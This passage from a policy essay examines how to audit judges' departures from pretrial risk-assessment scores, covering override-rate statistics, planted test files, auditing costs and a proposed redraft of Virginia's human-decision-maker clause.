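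New Jersey's court records lacked the fields needed to measure how often judges followed recommendations against release. In 2026, legislators asked how many people charged with certain gun offences had been denied release under recent amendments, which require pretrial officers to recommend against releasing such defendants. The New Jersey Judiciary replied that it did not track decisions that way. A preliminary count linked 74 of 146 charges to a defendant whom a judge had detained. The count did not show how many detention requests prosecutors had made or how many charges belonged to the same person, so it cannot be used as an adherence rate.

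With a good log, the simplest check is to compare override rates for different groups at the same score. Hell Gate, a New York news site, reported on an outside study that did this and found that the city's judges departed from their tool's recommendations more often for Black and Hispanic defendants. Such comparisons are reliable for a whole city but much less so for one judge. Suppose a judge decides 50 cases in each of two groups and has a 20% chance of overriding the tool in each case. Luck alone could easily produce a gap of up to 16 percentage points between the two groups' override rates. With 500 cases in each group, that gap shrinks to about 5 points.

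Because override rates cannot show whether the overrides were right, auditors can compare reviewers' results with the tool's at the same release rate. This comparison requires many reviewers who receive similar cases, and even then it is more informative about the group than about individual reviewers. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city averaged about 610 cases each, and the estimates for individual judges were still imprecise.

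### Planted cases

An auditor can test individual reviewers more directly by giving them files whose errors the auditor already knows. Some files would contain a mistake, such as another person's conviction, and others would be sound. Without the sound files, a reviewer who overrode every score would get a perfect mark.

The pass mark for reviewers should depend on how common errors are in real work. Suppose a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors and wrongly overrides 2 of 20 sound files. If 10 of every 100 real files contain an error, then at those rates the reviewer would correct 7 errors and introduce 9. Reviewers should therefore be very reluctant to override where errors are rare, and more willing where a faulty database makes them common.

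Planted files can test whether reviewers notice bad inputs or a missing record, but not whether they forecast well, because nobody knows in advance what a particular defendant will do. Reviewers may also work more carefully if they suspect a test. Allegheny's database fault came close to being such a test, and it was informative partly because nobody had planned it.

A benefits office or a bank could mix test files into the ordinary queue, as long as someone removes them before they affect a real person. A court can hardly do the same, because a hearing needs a real defendant. Judges could instead decide test cases in training, as 340 judges did with an invented case for Skeem and colleagues' study.

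### Costs, and the limits on auditing judges

Auditing a sample takes much less time than lengthening every decision. If New Jersey had someone spend an hour re-examining 1 in every 100 of its 2024 cases, the work would take about 550 hours, compared with 9,100 for ten extra minutes per case. Building the log would cost more, and the money is also needed elsewhere. The New Jersey Judiciary says it needs $12.4 million a year on top of about $24 million to staff its pretrial programme fully.

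Judicial independence limits what anyone can do with the results. A company can retrain or reassign an employee who keeps making bad overrides. If a governor or legislature did that to a judge, other judges would learn to decide cases in ways that protected their own statistics, which would often mean following the tool. How far a legislature can regulate judges also depends on the state's constitution.

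Publishing each judge's record has a similar problem where judges are elected, because bail judges became more likely just before an election to follow recommendations to detain. Albright cites a 2024 study by Almog and others in which mistakes had worse consequences for decision-makers when an AI could publicly overrule them. It is safer to publish figures for each court and give judges their own results in private. This loses some accountability, because voters would not learn which judges do badly.

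Courts can also act on the results without another branch of government having to discipline anyone. In New Jersey, appeal judges corrected individual decisions, and the state Supreme Court rewrote its own rule on recommendations.

### A redraft of Virginia's sentence

For decisions from pretrial detention to parole, the Code of Virginia leaves each decision to the official responsible for it and otherwise requires only "the involvement of a human decision-maker". The redraft below keeps that requirement and adds clauses that apply when the decision-maker has a tool's output and the decision could put or keep someone in jail or prison.

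"Proven" means evidence from real decisions shows that the clause can work. "Plausible" means the evidence supports the reasoning behind the clause but does not test the clause itself. "Untested" means the main studies of judges and caseworkers did not test anything similar, although research on other kinds of reviewer may have.

| Added clause | Finding behind it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The decision-maker may depart from any recommendation or prediction. | Allegheny's workers could offset faulty scores because the scores did not bind them. | Proven to be necessary, but not sufficient |
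| 2. Harsher and more lenient departures shall require the same approvals. | ICE supervisors overruled some officers' decisions to release people. | Plausible |
| 3. The decision-maker and the parties' lawyers shall receive the score, the factors behind it and the records from which those factors come. | The judge in the Mercedes case corrected a factor that the PSA listed openly. | Plausible |
| 4. The decision-maker shall record a provisional decision before seeing the output. | Seeing the PSA moved Dane County's commissioners towards its recommendations without a detectable improvement. | Untested |
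| 5. A decision-maker who cannot check a material factor in time shall disregard the output, or may postpone the decision for up to 24 hours. | Kentucky's judges had a few minutes, but child-protection teams did well with little time. | Untested |
| 6. For every departure, and every order to detain or imprison, the decision-maker shall state in writing a fact specific to the case and its source. The output is not a sufficient reason. | Kentucky accepted "flight risk". New Jersey's courts have enforced a written duty. | Plausible |
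| 7. No public body shall penalise a decision-maker because one person whom they lawfully released later missed court or offended. | Albright found that recommendations changed decisions without adding information about risk. | Plausible |
| 8. Before using a tool, the decision-maker shall assess practice files, some containing errors, and receive the results. | Training and warnings alone have not removed automation bias. | Untested |
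| 9. The courts shall log every output, recommendation, provisional and final decision, and reason, and publish yearly results for each court. | Angelova and colleagues used court records to show that most judges did worse than a tool. | Proven as a way to find bad overrides, untested as a way to reduce them |

Suppose a Virginia court used the PSA for the shoplifting suspect from Kentucky, whose 7 points for new arrest included 3 for a pending case. The magistrate reads the charge and provisionally decides to release him, then sees a score of 5 and a recommendation to detain. Under present law, the magistrate could detain him and write nothing about the score. Under the redraft, the magistrate would see the pending case listed as a factor and could look it up. If a court had dismissed that case a month before the arrest, the magistrate would give the dismissal as the written reason for releasing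 him and cite the record, which an auditor could quickly check.

The draft leaves out Colorado's ban on defaulting to the output because nobody can observe whether a judge has obeyed it. It instead requires a provisional decision and a written fact, which are imperfect substitutes but leave a record. Clause 7 is the weakest part. Because Virginia's legislature elects the state's judges, it would mainly be making a promise about its own behaviour, which a later legislature could ignore.

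Three of the nine clauses are untested, so Virginia should not impose them everywhere at once. It could introduce them in randomly chosen courts, have outside researchers compare the results, and let each clause expire after a few years unless the legislature renews it. The comparison would need many cases. Dane County's first 1,891 cases gave a margin of error of about 7 percentage points on the change in errors, and halving that would require four times as many cases, or about 7,600. Assigning whole courts instead of single cases would require even more, since cases in the same court tend to resemble one another.
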